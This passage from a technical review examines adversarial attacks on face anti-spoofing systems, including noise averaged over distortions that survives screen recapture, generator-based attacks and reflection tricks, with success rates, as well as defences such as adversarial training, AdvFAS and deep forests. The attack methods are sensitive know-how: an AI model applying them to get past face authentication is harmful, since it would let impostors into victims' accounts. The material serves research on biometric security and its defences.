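Suppose there are only two possible recaptures, one perfectly straight and one slightly rotated. With noise A, the network gives a live probability of 0.99 for the straight picture and 0.02 for the rotated one. With noise B, it gives 0.80 for both. The loss is −ln(p), so A's average loss is (0.01 + 3.91) / 2 = 1.96, while B's is 0.22. Expectation over transformation minimizes this average, so it chooses B, whereas an ordinary attack would choose A because it uses only the straight picture.

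The attack program rotated and sheared each image by up to 5 degrees, changed its size, position and brightness by up to 15%, and changed its perspective and contrast by smaller amounts. It also blurred the image mildly and shifted its hue and saturation. It applied all of these distortions in random order and averaged the loss over 2,000 distorted copies of each image.

None of these distortions imitates moiré or the monitor's pixel grid. The starting photograph contains one real example of such traces, but the objective doesn't model the new traces that the second recapture will add. The noise presumably succeeds by moving the score so far towards "live" that the new traces can't move it back to "spoof".

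In a 2021 lecture, *Deep learning security and biometric-based authentication*, Barni gave a calculation that helps explain why ordinary noise is fragile. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights w. Random noise with standard deviation σ typically shifts the score by about σ‖w‖. If the attacker aligns noise of the same strength with the weights, it shifts the score by:

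σ√n‖w‖

Noise aligned with the network's weights is √n times as effective as random noise of the same size, where n is the number of pixel values, or about 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. Photographing the screen moves, blurs and recolours the noise, so even if most of it survives, it may no longer line up with the weights. Expectation over transformation is a method for finding noise that stays reasonably well aligned after these changes.

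The full objective also required the distorted picture to still contain a detectable face and match the victim. In practice, Zhang and colleagues dropped both conditions and limited the total noise instead. They reasoned that noise computed against an anti-spoofing network usually has little effect on networks trained for other tasks.

### What passed after recapture

The experiment used 160 photographs of a screen, showing nine people in total. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues displayed and recaptured all 160 before adding any noise, and the detector rejected every one.

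They tried five standard attacks and their own, each at two noise strengths. In the table, "direct" means they fed the image file straight to the anti-spoofing network. "Recaptured" means they displayed the image on a screen, photographed it and sent the photo through the whole authentication system.

| Attack | Stronger noise, direct | Stronger noise, recaptured | Weaker noise, direct | Weaker noise, recaptured |
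|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 85.0% | 27.0% | 87.3% | 8.8% |
| One-step gradient | 77.2% | 36.0% | 86.3% | 18.9% |
| Iterative gradient | 100% | 39.5% | 100% | 27.4% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% | 32.5% | 100% | 13.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 42.2% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Averaged over distortions | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 75.0% |

The basic iterative method is similar to projected gradient descent. Like the other two iterative attacks, it fooled the network every time when its images were fed in directly, but more than half of those images failed after being recaptured from a screen. Averaging over distortions kept most of them effective.

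The averaged attack's advantage must come mainly from the pattern of its noise, because the standard attacks used about the same amount. Realistic skin doesn't explain these results, since the altered pictures were less faithful to the victim's face than the unaltered ones, which the detector had rejected every time.

Most of the failures also happened at the anti-spoofing stage, which accounted for 26 of the 28 failures with the stronger noise and 38 of the 40 with the weaker noise. The matcher accounted for the other two in each case, and face detection never failed.

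In some images, the altered face was slightly out of line with the body and background, which a better detector might notice. Zhang and colleagues realigned 100 images by hand, and 80% of them passed, so the misalignment can't have been what fooled the detector.

### Three attempts

Many authentication systems let a user try again after a rejection. Zhang and colleagues calculated the chance that an attacker gets through at least once in three attempts, using a different altered picture each time. If N pictures of a victim exist and F of them fail, the chance is:

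P = 1 − C(F, 3) / C(N, 3)

Here C(N, 3) is the number of ways to choose three pictures from N, and C(F, 3) is the number of ways to choose three that all fail. For one of the nine people, 9 of 20 pictures with the stronger noise failed:

P = 1 − C(9, 3) / C(20, 3) = 1 − 84 / 1,140 = 92.6%

The average over the nine people was 97.0% for the stronger noise and 95.8% for the weaker. Barni's lecture, which cites the journal version, gives a range of 85% to 98% for three attempts.

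The formula gives 100% for anyone with two or fewer failures, because an attacker who draws three different pictures must draw at least one that works. Seven of the nine people had a result of 100% with the stronger noise for this reason, but that result doesn't mean the attack was certain to work on them. If each attempt instead had an independent 45% chance of failing, the example above would give 1 − 0.45³ = 90.9%, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

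A greater risk is that all three attempts fail for the same reason. The counts come from one phone in one laboratory, and on another phone the noise might not work for any picture. Further attempts would then do little to help.

The standard attacks look more dangerous when an attacker can retry. Zhang and colleagues conclude that applying them directly doesn't work, but the basic iterative method passed 42.2% of the time with the stronger noise. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. The figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated on a few victims, but a bank still couldn't treat this as a failed attack.

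### Visible noise, known weights and a familiar phone

Zhang and colleagues measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the typical size of the change:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change)

Lower decibel values mean more noise. The stronger set averaged 21.97 decibels and the weaker set 24.73, which correspond to typical changes of about 20 and 15 brightness levels per pixel value. In Xu and colleagues' white-box test, the largest change to any value was apparently 8 levels. Changes of 15 to 20 levels are easy to see on a face. Zhang and colleagues retouched one picture in Photoshop to make it look more natural, and it still passed, but one example doesn't give a success rate. A guard beside an airport gate would probably become suspicious of a noisy image, but nobody is watching an unattended phone.

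The attack also requires the weights of the anti-spoofing network, which a company would normally keep private. Xu and colleagues describe physical adversarial patterns as a less studied threat that usually takes expertise, computing power and repeated use of the victim's network. Barni's lecture lists similar obstacles, including query limits and image processing that damages the adversarial noise.

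The attacker's phone, the target's phone and the phone that produced the training spoofs were all the same model, and all the pictures came from the same laboratory setup. This could bias the result in either direction. It helps the attacker, because the test photographs closely match what the target's camera will record, but it also helps the detector, which was trained on thousands of spoofs made with the monitor and phone model used in the attack. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

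The 160 images are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they show only nine people and success varied widely between them. With the stronger noise, every picture of three of the people passed, but only 8 of 20 pictures of another person did. The weaker noise got 15 of that person's 20 pictures through, and it also did better for two others. The gap between 82.5% and 75% therefore matters less than the fact that both rates are far above the zero baseline.

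### Newer detectors

Later studies have reproduced the main finding on newer networks, though none of those described here repeated the whole experiment. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closest in *FLDATN*. They displayed adversarial faces on a laptop-sized screen, photographed them with an Honor phone and sent the pictures through face detection, anti-spoofing and matching. Their targets included CDCN++, a successor to the central difference network, which they changed to output a live-or-spoof decision instead of a depth map, and DenseNet-161, a standard convolutional network retrained for anti-spoofing.

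When the attacker had full access to the network, the basic iterative method got 78.7% of recaptured images past CDCN++ and 98.0% past DenseNet-161. Both rates are much higher than the 42.2% that the same method achieved in 2019. Peng and colleagues write that they used the 2019 study's image transformations, which may have made the noise more robust, but they don't explain exactly how they applied them to this method.

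DenseNet-161 was better at catching ordinary recaptures, with an ACER of 0.08% compared with 4.97% for the modified CDCN++, but it was easier to fool with computed noise. Peng and colleagues seem to have used the same kind of training data as the 2019 study, with live images from the original collection and spoofs from their own phone. Some of DenseNet-161's near-perfect accuracy may therefore have come from telling the cameras apart.

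The matcher was a larger obstacle than in 2019. It accepted only 82.1% of the faces with noise computed on DenseNet-161, which reduced the success rate against the whole system to 76.5%. For CDCN++, the overall rate was 73.8%. The assumption that anti-spoofing noise barely affects recognition doesn't always hold when the noise is this strong. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* targets the two kinds of network together.

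Peng and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs access to the exact network being attacked. They computed noise on DenseNet-161 using the basic iterative method, and the table shows how often each anti-spoofing network accepted recaptured images containing that noise.

| Network tested | Images accepted |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 (the same network) | 98.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 84.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 26.8% |
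| ResNet-152 | 18.3% |
| CDCN++ | 16.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 16.5% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet-50 | 6.3% |
| VGG-19 | under 0.1% |

The noise transferred well to a close relative of DenseNet-161 and poorly to most of the other networks. Noise computed on CDCN++ transferred even less well, and only 0% to 5.8% of images got past the other seven networks. These gradient attacks needed white-box access to the target network, or at least access to a very similar one.

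The study shares several limits with the 2019 one. It used the same phone and surroundings in training and in the attack, and most of the noise was about as strong as in 2019, at roughly 20 decibels. Carlini and Wagner's method needed less noise, at 26.75 decibels, and still got 70.1% of images past CDCN++. Peng and colleagues also combined expectation over transformation with the fast gradient sign method on 12 faces, again averaging over 2,000 distorted copies. Success varied greatly from face to face, as it had in 2019.

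*AdvGen* (Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues, 2023) tested more detectors and used both prints and screens. It found almost the same loss from recapture, with the basic iterative method's success rate falling from 98.0% to 41.2%. Expectation over transformation did better on all ten detectors, but its success rate was still only 48% to 58%. The 2018 noise-modelling detector of Jourabloo and colleagues was the easiest to fool.

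These lower figures don't necessarily contradict the 82.5% from 2019. Patnaik and colleagues used expectation over transformation as a baseline for their own trained generator, which the next section covers. They don't say that they started from recaptured photographs or used the same distortions. The altered images were also of poor quality, with a structural similarity to the originals of 0.38, where 1 means identical. Their results support the claim that averaging over distortions helps, but don't show that it reliably reaches 80%.

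An attacker may not need computed noise if the detector doesn't recognise the screen. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a pane of glass to reflect one face over another in front of a camera. To avoid recruiting volunteers, they displayed photographs on a MacBook screen as the genuine faces and recaptured them with an iPhone 15 Pro Max. Three anti-spoofing detectors classified fewer than 6.67% of these plain recaptures as spoofs, although all of them were screen replays. Fitzsimmons and Czajka treat this low rate as a reason to accept the photographs as stand-ins for live people. They had trained two of the three detectors on older public collections that include screen replays.

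## Adversarial faces made by generators, and defences against them

The 2019 attack by Zhang, Tondi and Barni is slow to compute for every picture because it averages the loss over 2,000 distorted copies each time. An attacker can avoid this by training a generator, a neural network that takes in a face and outputs the change to make to it. Training is slow, but the generator can then alter each new face in a single pass.

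### Training once instead of optimising every image

A gradient attack solves a separate problem for each image to find its perturbation δ. The weights of a generator G are instead trained on a large collection of faces x so that the perturbation G(x) works well on average. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) calls this a semi-white-box attack because the attacker needs access to a network during training but not afterwards.

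Generators also tend to make smoother changes than the fast gradient sign method, which covers the face in fine noise. That method's objective doesn't penalise noise within the limit ε, but a generator's loss usually contains extra terms. One comes from a discriminator that learns to tell altered faces from unaltered ones. The discriminator can easily recognise speckled skin, so the generator can lower its loss by making smoother changes. Another term compares face-matching templates before and after the change, which discourages the generator from distorting the person's features. Liu, Qi and Torr suggested that convolutional generators make nearby pixels strongly correlated, which may also make the changes smoother.

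Kilany and Mahfouz illustrate the difference with AdvFaces, a generator aimed at face matchers. It concentrates its changes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and produces cleaner-looking images than the two standard gradient methods. It still prevented a matcher from recognising the right person in 97.22% of attempts. Smoothness isn't guaranteed, because it depends on how much weight the attacker gives each term, and a discriminator penalises only the flaws it has learned to detect.

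### AdvGen's simulated prints and screens

Patnaik and colleagues built AdvGen in 2023 to generate faces that fool anti-spoofing networks even after being printed or displayed. To address the double-recapture problem this creates, they trained a second network to imitate recapture.

This simulator, IdGAN, learns to turn a live face into a picture of a print or screen. It has one generator that converts live faces to spoofs and another that converts them back, with a discriminator for each direction. A further loss term compares the original with the round-trip result pixel by pixel, so that the simulator can't output some other face. An identity term adds 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two templates to the loss. This term is 0 when the templates point in the same direction and 0.1 when their similarity is 0.9. Patnaik and colleagues also rotated, cropped and resized the training pictures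 to vary the simulated spoofs.

In the next stage, a pretrained network splits each simulated spoof into a live face and noise, much as the 2018 noise model of Jourabloo and colleagues does. Expectation over transformation supplies geometric distortions. AdvGen's own generator then learns a perturbation by minimising the average of:

L = λ₁ · max(ε₁, ‖physical noise‖) + λ₂ · max(ε₂, ‖geometric distortion‖) + λ₃ · [1 − cos(x, x + G(x))] + λ₄ · L(GAN)

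The λ values set the weight of each term, and cos compares the templates of the original and altered faces. The first two terms penalise only large changes. If ε₁ is 3, noise of size 2 gives a loss of 3 and noise of size 5 gives a loss of 5, so reducing the noise below 3 does not lower the loss. This allows changes strong enough to survive capture by a camera. The last term comes from a discriminator that scores the picture patch by patch, which makes it sensitive to local texture.

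The formula contains no term for an anti-spoofing network's decision, although an earlier equation in the paper does. If the formula is complete, only the discriminator directly pushes the generator to make faces that look live. That would be consistent with Patnaik's 2024 thesis, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Face Presentation Attack Detection Systems*, which classes AdvGen as a black-box attack. The thesis also describes a related white-box attack, AdvPrint, which sends gradients back through the simulated printing process.

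Patnaik and colleagues tested AdvGen on ten detectors and four datasets (SiW, MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU). Its highest success rate was 82.01%, well above that of expectation over transformation in the same study. The thesis shows examples that still passed after the researchers rotated or folded the print, moved the camera or changed the brightness.

With AdvGen, it is harder to tell whether realistic texture or adversarial noise fools the detector. Unlike the visibly noisy attack of 2019, AdvGen has a discriminator that rewards patches resembling live skin, so realism may have contributed to its success. Testing this would require comparing acceptance rates with and without the discriminator on the same detectors.

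The generator in Peng and colleagues' FLDATN (2024) compresses a face and rebuilds it with small changes. They left out the discriminator, which makes training faster, and trained the generator against CDCN++ on OULU-NPU. A visual loss keeps each altered image close to its original, for both live and spoof faces. For spoofs, a second loss pushes the features that CDCN++ extracts from the altered image away from those of the original. The attacker therefore needs CDCN++'s internal features but not the loss function its developers used.

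Peng and colleagues report that FLDATN's images transfer to other detectors better than those of gradient attacks. With CDCN++ as the surrogate, gradient attacks are easy to beat, because the noise they computed on it hardly transferred at all.

### Which parts of a detector are easiest to attack

Many detectors learn additional tasks alongside the live-or-spoof decision, such as estimating depth. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models*, attacked these tasks one at a time to find out which could change the final decision. They used the CelebA-Spoof dataset and four underlying networks, three of them convolutional and the fourth a Swin Transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another.

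The table shows how often each network still made the right live-or-spoof decision after a one-step attack on each task.

| Task attacked | VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Facial attributes | 78.5% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 46.2% |
| Reflection map | 64.8% | 33.4% | 33.0% | 34.1% |
| Depth map | 44.8% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 33.0% |
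| Type of spoof | 34.6% | 24.4% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| Illumination | 27.4% | 23.2% | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Live or spoof | 28.8% | 9.5% | 27.4% | 9.6% |

Attacking the live-or-spoof output directly did the most damage to every network except VGG. Facial attributes, such as hair colour or glasses, mattered least, and Yang and colleagues consider them redundant for telling live faces from spoofs. The attack was strong, since its limit of 0.2 allows changes of about 51 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

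Yang and colleagues conclude that VGG and DenseNet are more robust than the other two, but their transfer test casts doubt on this. Noise computed on other networks cut VGG's accuracy to about 12% and DenseNet's to about 10%, while noise computed from each network's own gradients left accuracies of 28.8% and 27.4%. As with CDCN in the 2024 test, the network's own gradients seem to have been a poor basis for the attack. An attacker who knows VGG's weights can still compute the noise on ResNet instead.

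These attacks used semantic feature augmentation. Two small networks learn maps of the changes that make the target network more likely to output "live" or "spoof", and local binary patterns weight the maps so that they follow the image's texture. The attack program adds a map to the image before computing the gradient. The next table shows the attack success rate against ResNet-18.

| Attack | No augmentation | Maps without texture weighting | Full augmentation |
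|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 69.0% | 71.2% | 91.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 72.4% | 84.0% | 91.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 70.5% | 88.3% | 94.7% |
| Spatial distortion | 47.9% | 80.0% | 94.4% |
| Sparse (few pixels changed) | 12.6% | 67.6% | 78.3% |

Texture weighting added between 6 and 20 percentage points. This supports the view that these detectors depend on texture, with evidence from anti-spoofing itself rather than from experiments on animals and objects. Yang and colleagues report an average gain of nearly 40% from full augmentation, but the average over the nine attack settings they list is 28 percentage points.

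Some of this gain may come from a larger change to the image. The maps alone, with no adversarial noise, fooled ResNet-18 71.3% of the time. One formula in the paper uses the map only to choose the direction of the noise and leaves it out of the final image. If the maps-only test had followed that formula, the image would have been unchanged and the success rate close to zero, so the map evidently stayed in the image in that test. If it also stayed in for the other tests, the augmented attacks changed the image more than the plain ones did.

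The same problem makes the results for depth and reflection poor evidence that either is a weak point. Without augmentation, attacking the depth task changed ResNet-18's decision 0.41% of the time, and attacking the reflection task changed it 0.01% of the time. With augmentation, both rates rose to about 67%, which is still lower than the rate the maps achieved alone.

When Yang and colleagues attacked the final decision instead, the depth maps from ResNet, DenseNet and the Swin Transformer barely changed. A fooled network may therefore classify a printed face as live even though its depth map still shows a flat surface. A defender could check for this mismatch, but an attacker who knew about the check could target both outputs.

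### Adversarial training and its cost

The most common defence against gradient noise is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvFAS*, write its aim as:

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over ξ of L(f(x + ξ), y) ], with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ξ for the perturbation. At each training step, the program looks for the perturbation that most raises the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The search usually uses projected gradient descent, so each update needs several extra gradient calculations.

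The toy detector from earlier in the report shows why this can reduce accuracy on clean images. Its recaptured row was 120, 126, 118, 127, 119 and its live row was 120, 121, 122, 121, 120, so no pixel differs by more than 6 levels. Training to protect against changes of up to 6 levels requires the network to reject every row within 6 levels of the recaptured row, including the live row, so no detector can meet this requirement and also accept the live face. Real prints and screens differ from live skin over many more pixels, but some of the differences are faint enough to cause the same conflict.

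Chen and colleagues used WMCA, a dataset that includes prints, replays and masks, to compare their method with adversarial training. The adversarial images were spoofs with added noise, and the table shows the share of images each network classified correctly.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, adversarial | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 5.6% | 89.9% | 20.3% |
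| Adversarial | 27.4% | 90.2% | 21.0% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial, also perturbing the weights | 79.3% | 97.3% | 30.1% | 100% |
| AdvFAS | 90.3% | 98.0% | 88.6% | 97.8% |

The clean-image scores in the paper's experiments on WMCA are suspicious, so they may not be good evidence that adversarial training ruins performance on ordinary images. Many adversarially trained networks score about 21% on clean images, and three score exactly 79.27%. These two figures add up to about 100%, as they would if each network gave every clean image the same answer.

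One group of networks probably rejects everything, which also gives it a perfect score on adversarial images because they are all spoofs. The other group probably accepts every clean image and rejects every noisy one, so it detects noise instead of spoofs. Neither kind of network would be useful to a bank, so the comparison seems to show failed training runs. We can't use it to estimate how much accuracy a network would lose in a successful run.

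Two other networks, FAS-wrapper and PatchNet, did better on clean images after adversarial training with the smaller noise limit, but their accuracy still fell from about 92% to 74%. A network that always gave the more common answer would score 79%.

Kilany and Mahfouz describe a milder trade-off in face matching, where adversarial training improves robustness but distorts the templates and lowers accuracy on clean pictures. They list newer training methods that reduce the loss of accuracy, including TRADES, which explicitly balances robustness and clean accuracy. They also warn that a network trained against one kind of attack can remain vulnerable to others.

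The standard white-box test of adversarial training already assumes an informed attacker, because the attacker computes the noise on the retrained network. But passing this test means little if the network rejects every image or treats noise as the sign of a spoof.

### AdvFAS and its second score

AdvFAS tries to keep the original detector's accuracy by giving the network a second output. The first output is the usual live score f(x). The second, called the corrector, estimates whether that score is right and outputs a number g(x) between 0 and 1. The final decision uses their product:

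ES(x) = f(x) · g(x)

Suppose a print with added noise gets a live score of 0.95. If the corrector outputs 0.05, their product is about 0.05 and the system rejects the print. For a live face with scores of 0.90 and 0.98, the product is about 0.88 and the face passes. Both outputs share most of the network, so the corrector adds little computation. During training, the adversarial images affect the corrector's loss but not the detector's, which helps protect accuracy on clean images.

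Chen and colleagues present a proof that the two scores separate correct decisions from mistakes. For spoofs that the detector wrongly accepts, the proof holds if the corrector's error is small enough. That is a large assumption, because an attacker will look for images on which the corrector is wrong.

The argument fails for live faces that the detector wrongly rejects. It requires the product to equal 1, but g(x) can't exceed 1, so a live score of 0.3 can't give a product above 0.3. AdvFAS can therefore overturn the detector's acceptances but not its rejections. This limitation affects convenience more than security, and it doesn't affect the measured results.

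AdvFAS performs well against the attacks it was built for. On WMCA, it correctly rejected 92% to 98% of spoofs with gradient noise, depending on the network, and 75% to 90% of those with a visible adversarial patch. Five attacks each succeeded at least 71.8% of the time against three published detectors without such a defence, and several succeeded every time.

Chen and colleagues also tested AdvFAS against an attacker who knew about the corrector. They tried four objectives that targeted both outputs at once. Accuracy on adversarial images fell, but the average over clean and adversarial images stayed at 70% or more, which they attribute to the coupling between the scores. The average hides how much the attacker gained. If accuracy on clean images stayed at 90%, an overall average of 70% means:

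(90 + a) / 2 = 70, so a = 50

At that level, about half of the adversarial spoofs would get through. This is still much better than an undefended network, but a criminal who could try three times would usually succeed.

### Decision trees that read texture codes

Another defence avoids neural networks altogether. *Learning deep forest with multi-scale Local Binary Pattern features for face anti-spoofing* (Cai and Chen, 2019) argues that adversarial noise transfers between different models that use similar features, but transfers poorly when the features differ. Noise computed on raw pixels should thus have less effect on a detector that uses only local binary patterns.

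Their detector counts these patterns at three scales in each colour channel and passes the counts to a deep forest, a stack of layers that each contain many decision trees. The trees sort images by comparing feature values with thresholds. Each layer passes its results to the next, which also receives pattern counts at another scale.

In *Learning deep forest for face anti-spoofing*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the detector on adversarial images, which the 2019 paper hadn't done. They used the fast gradient sign method to compute the noise on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with images from Replay-Attack, and gave the same adversarial images to the other detectors. The table shows equal error rates.

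| Detector | No noise | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 49.9% |
| CDCN | 0.01% | 16.5% | 21.2% | 35.5% |
| Vision transformer with S-Adapter | 0.002% | 8.8% | 13.3% | 37.4% |
| Deep forest | 0% | 0.04% | 0.65% | 2.2% |

The forest was much less sensitive to AlexNet's noise. Cai and colleagues say this is because decision trees don't learn by gradient descent and because converting pixels to texture codes reduces the effect of the noise.

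The second reason is doubtful, since these codes can be very sensitive. If a pixel has a value of 120 and its neighbour 119, the neighbour contributes a 0, but raising the neighbour by one level changes that digit to a 1. Strong noise on smooth skin should therefore scramble many codes. The forest may have kept rejecting the noisy spoofs because their scrambled codes look even less like those of live skin than a print's codes do. An attacker targeting the forest would choose changes that move the code counts towards those of live faces.

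Cai and colleagues didn't test such an attack. The lack of gradients would slow an attacker down, but a query attack doesn't need gradients. An attacker could also train a substitute network on the same texture codes. The experiment therefore supports the argument about transfer, but it doesn't show that the forest resists an attacker who knows how it works.

The forest also makes more mistakes on ordinary images when conditions vary. Its equal error rate was 8.7% on CASIA and 10.9% on ROSE-YOUTU, compared with 1.0% and 1.8% for CDCN. Cai and colleagues recommend using the forest as a backup where the lighting is simple and consistent, or combining it with a neural network.

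### Attacks the defences have not faced

The experiments on AdvFAS and the deep forest used gradient noise and patches, but no faces from AdvGen or FLDATN. This gap matters because a detector that rejects speckled images might miss a generator's smoother changes. Kilany and Mahfouz report that attackers can bypass many methods for detecting adversarial images and that add-on defences tend to fit the particular attacks in their training data.

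Defences can also weaken protection that already exists. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* that anti-spoofing models detect many adversarial faces designed only to fool a matcher, so the paper's attack targets both models together. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on images of volunteers wearing adversarial masks made to fool a matcher. An ordinary detector recognised 93.2% of the images as attacks, but the defence AdvFAS recognised only 78.1%. On printed adversarial glasses aimed at anti-spoofing, AdvFAS did better, catching 88.5% compared with the ordinary detector's 20.4%.

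Some newer attacks don't compute any noise. Fitzsimmons and Czajka's Ghost Attack uses a reflected face, and with the reflection at full strength, the three anti-spoofing detectors accepted between 79.5% and 94.5% of the frames.

The reflection did not cause that. The detectors accepted most of the laptop-screen pictures without it, and it lowered the acceptance rate for two of the three detectors. A defence against adversarial noise would not help a detector that fails to recognise the screen.

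## Training one detector on physical and digital attacks together

Most of the detectors described so far were trained only on prints and screens, then tested on deepfakes or adversarial noise. They may have failed because they lacked training examples of these attacks, not because texture is a poor cue. The ResNet-50 that Xu and colleagues trained on two datasets provided mixed evidence, since it caught deepfakes like those in its training data but missed those from another collection. Larger datasets now allow a better test of whether the training data was the problem.

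### Every attack on every person

*Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UniAttackData, a dataset of 1,800 people and 14 types of attack. The live videos, prints and screen replays come from CASIA-SURF CeFA, an existing collection of African, East Asian and Central Asian faces. Fang and colleagues applied twelve digital methods to each live video, six that swap or animate the face and six that add adversarial perturbations.

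The dataset's original paper gives a total of 29,706 videos, but later papers give 28,706. The smaller figure is probably right, because it is the sum of 1,800 live videos, 5,400 physical attacks (two prints and one replay per person) and 21,506 digital attacks.

Earlier joint datasets merged existing collections, so some people appeared only in certain kinds of video. If Anna appears only in deepfakes and Ben only in live video, a network can lower its loss by memorising their faces or the rooms behind them. In UniAttackData, each person appears live, printed, replayed and in twelve digital versions, so recognising someone no longer helps the network tell live faces from attacks.

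As evidence that controlling for identity matters, Fang and colleagues compare results on UniAttackData with results on a merger of OULU-NPU and FaceForensics++. ResNet-50 had an ACER of 1.35% on UniAttackData and 7.45% on the merged data, while CDCN had 1.40% and 17.42%. But the merged data also differ in their cameras, compression and attacks. Xu and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained on both OULU-NPU and FaceForensics++, had an ACER below 2% on each. Controlling for identity is sensible, but Fang and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure how much it helps.

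Other shortcuts may remain. All twelve digital methods changed only the face, which the software then combined with the original background. If that step left a trace, a network could use it to recognise every digital attack without learning anything about deepfakes or noise.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

UniAttackData has two test protocols. In protocol 1, the training and test images both include every type of attack. Protocol 2 leaves a whole category of attack out of training. In one half of it, the detector is trained on digital attacks and tested on physical ones, and in the other half the categories are swapped. Developers choose the threshold on validation images, which in protocol 2 include attacks only from the category used in training.

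The table combines results from Fang and colleagues with those from two later papers, *SUEDE* (Xie, Miao and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The last three detectors build on CLIP, a general-purpose model trained to match pictures with their captions. The protocol 2 figures are averages over that protocol's two halves.

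| Detector | Design | Familiar attacks: ACER | Unfamiliar category: ACER | Unfamiliar category: equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 1.35% | 34.6% | 19.5% |
| CDCN | convolutional | 1.40% | 34.3% | 29.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | vision transformer | 5.92% | 33.7% | 25.9% |
| CLIP | image and text | 1.17% | 18.2% | 18.1% |
| UniAttackDetection | CLIP-based | 0.52% | 22.4% | 15.7% |
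| SUEDE | CLIP with experts | 0.36% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| HiPTune | CLIP-based | 0.33% | 10.4% | not given |

Missing training data evidently explains much of why these networks fail. When trained on examples of every attack, a plain ResNet-50 and CDCN both made very few errors, so convolutional networks can separate these 14 attacks from live faces. When a whole category of attack was missing from training, the ACER of both rose to about 34%.

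Part of that rise comes from the threshold. ResNet-50 still separated the unfamiliar attacks from real faces fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.88 and an equal error rate of 19.5%. But a bank couldn't set the equal-error threshold in advance without examples of the new attack.

This also affects the comparison with newer models. ResNet-50's ACER is far above its equal error rate, as expected when the threshold is chosen on familiar attacks. For SUEDE and CLIP, the two figures are nearly equal in both protocols. Xie and colleagues may have set the SUEDE and CLIP thresholds on the test images, while taking the older results from a paper that did not. SUEDE's advantage over ResNet-50 shrinks from 22.6 percentage points on ACER to 7.6 on equal error rate.

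Results also differ widely between the two halves of protocol 2, which the averages don't show. SUEDE's standard deviation of 7.79 points implies an ACER of roughly 4% to 7% on one half and 17% to 20% on the other.

### Sending image patches to different experts

SUEDE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which different parts of the network can process different inputs. Xie and colleagues reasoned that prints and deepfakes leave different traces but also have much in common, including facial structure. They first added experts to an ordinary vision transformer, but this gave no significant improvement. SUEDE instead starts from CLIP and adds an expert that is always active.

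A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In each block of the network, the patches first exchange information, and a small subnetwork then processes each one. SUEDE replaces that subnetwork with one shared expert and four routed experts. For each patch, a gate chooses two of the four and gives them weights that add up to 1. The output is:

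y = SE(x) + Σ wᵢEᵢ(x)

Here x is the patch's representation, SE is the shared expert, Eᵢ is a routed expert and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose that for one feature of a patch, the shared expert outputs 1.0 and the two chosen experts output 2.0 and −1.0, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The result is 1.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 2.1. A patch with moiré might activate a different pair of experts than a patch on the edge of a swapped face.

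The shared expert starts with the weights of the CLIP subnetwork it replaces, so it keeps what CLIP has already learned. The training loss combines the classification error with two terms for the gate, one that encourages confident choices and one that distributes inputs evenly among the experts. Neither term assigns prints to one expert and deepfakes to another, so any such specialisation has to emerge during training, and a low error rate doesn't prove that it did.

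*Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses softer routing, in which every expert receives weighted mixtures of all the patches. Its training loss pushes the average live face and the average fake apart and pulls each image towards the average of its own class. Images far from their class average have a larger effect on training, which is meant to stop the network from neglecting unusual attacks.

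### Fifty-four types of attack

Covering more types of attack should help if gaps in the training data are the main problem. Liu and colleagues built UniAttackData+, a dataset of 697,347 videos of 2,875 people. Live faces appear in 18,250 of the videos, and the rest cover 54 types of attack. Fourteen types are physical, such as masks of plaster, resin or transparent material and photographs with holes cut for the eyes. Of the 40 digital types, 17 swap, edit or animate faces, 16 are adversarial and seven generate faces with diffusion models.

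Their own detector, HiPTune, also builds on CLIP. It learns a tree of prompts, which here are lists of adjustable numbers that steer the image network. The tree first separates physical from digital attacks, then branches into finer types, down to the material of a mask. For each picture, the detector selects one prompt at each level.

The table shows the ACER under three protocols. The first tests on new people with familiar attacks, the second on new methods within familiar attack types, and the third on masks and diffusion-generated faces after training on simpler attacks.

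| Detector | New people | New methods | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN++ (convolutional) | 12.8% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
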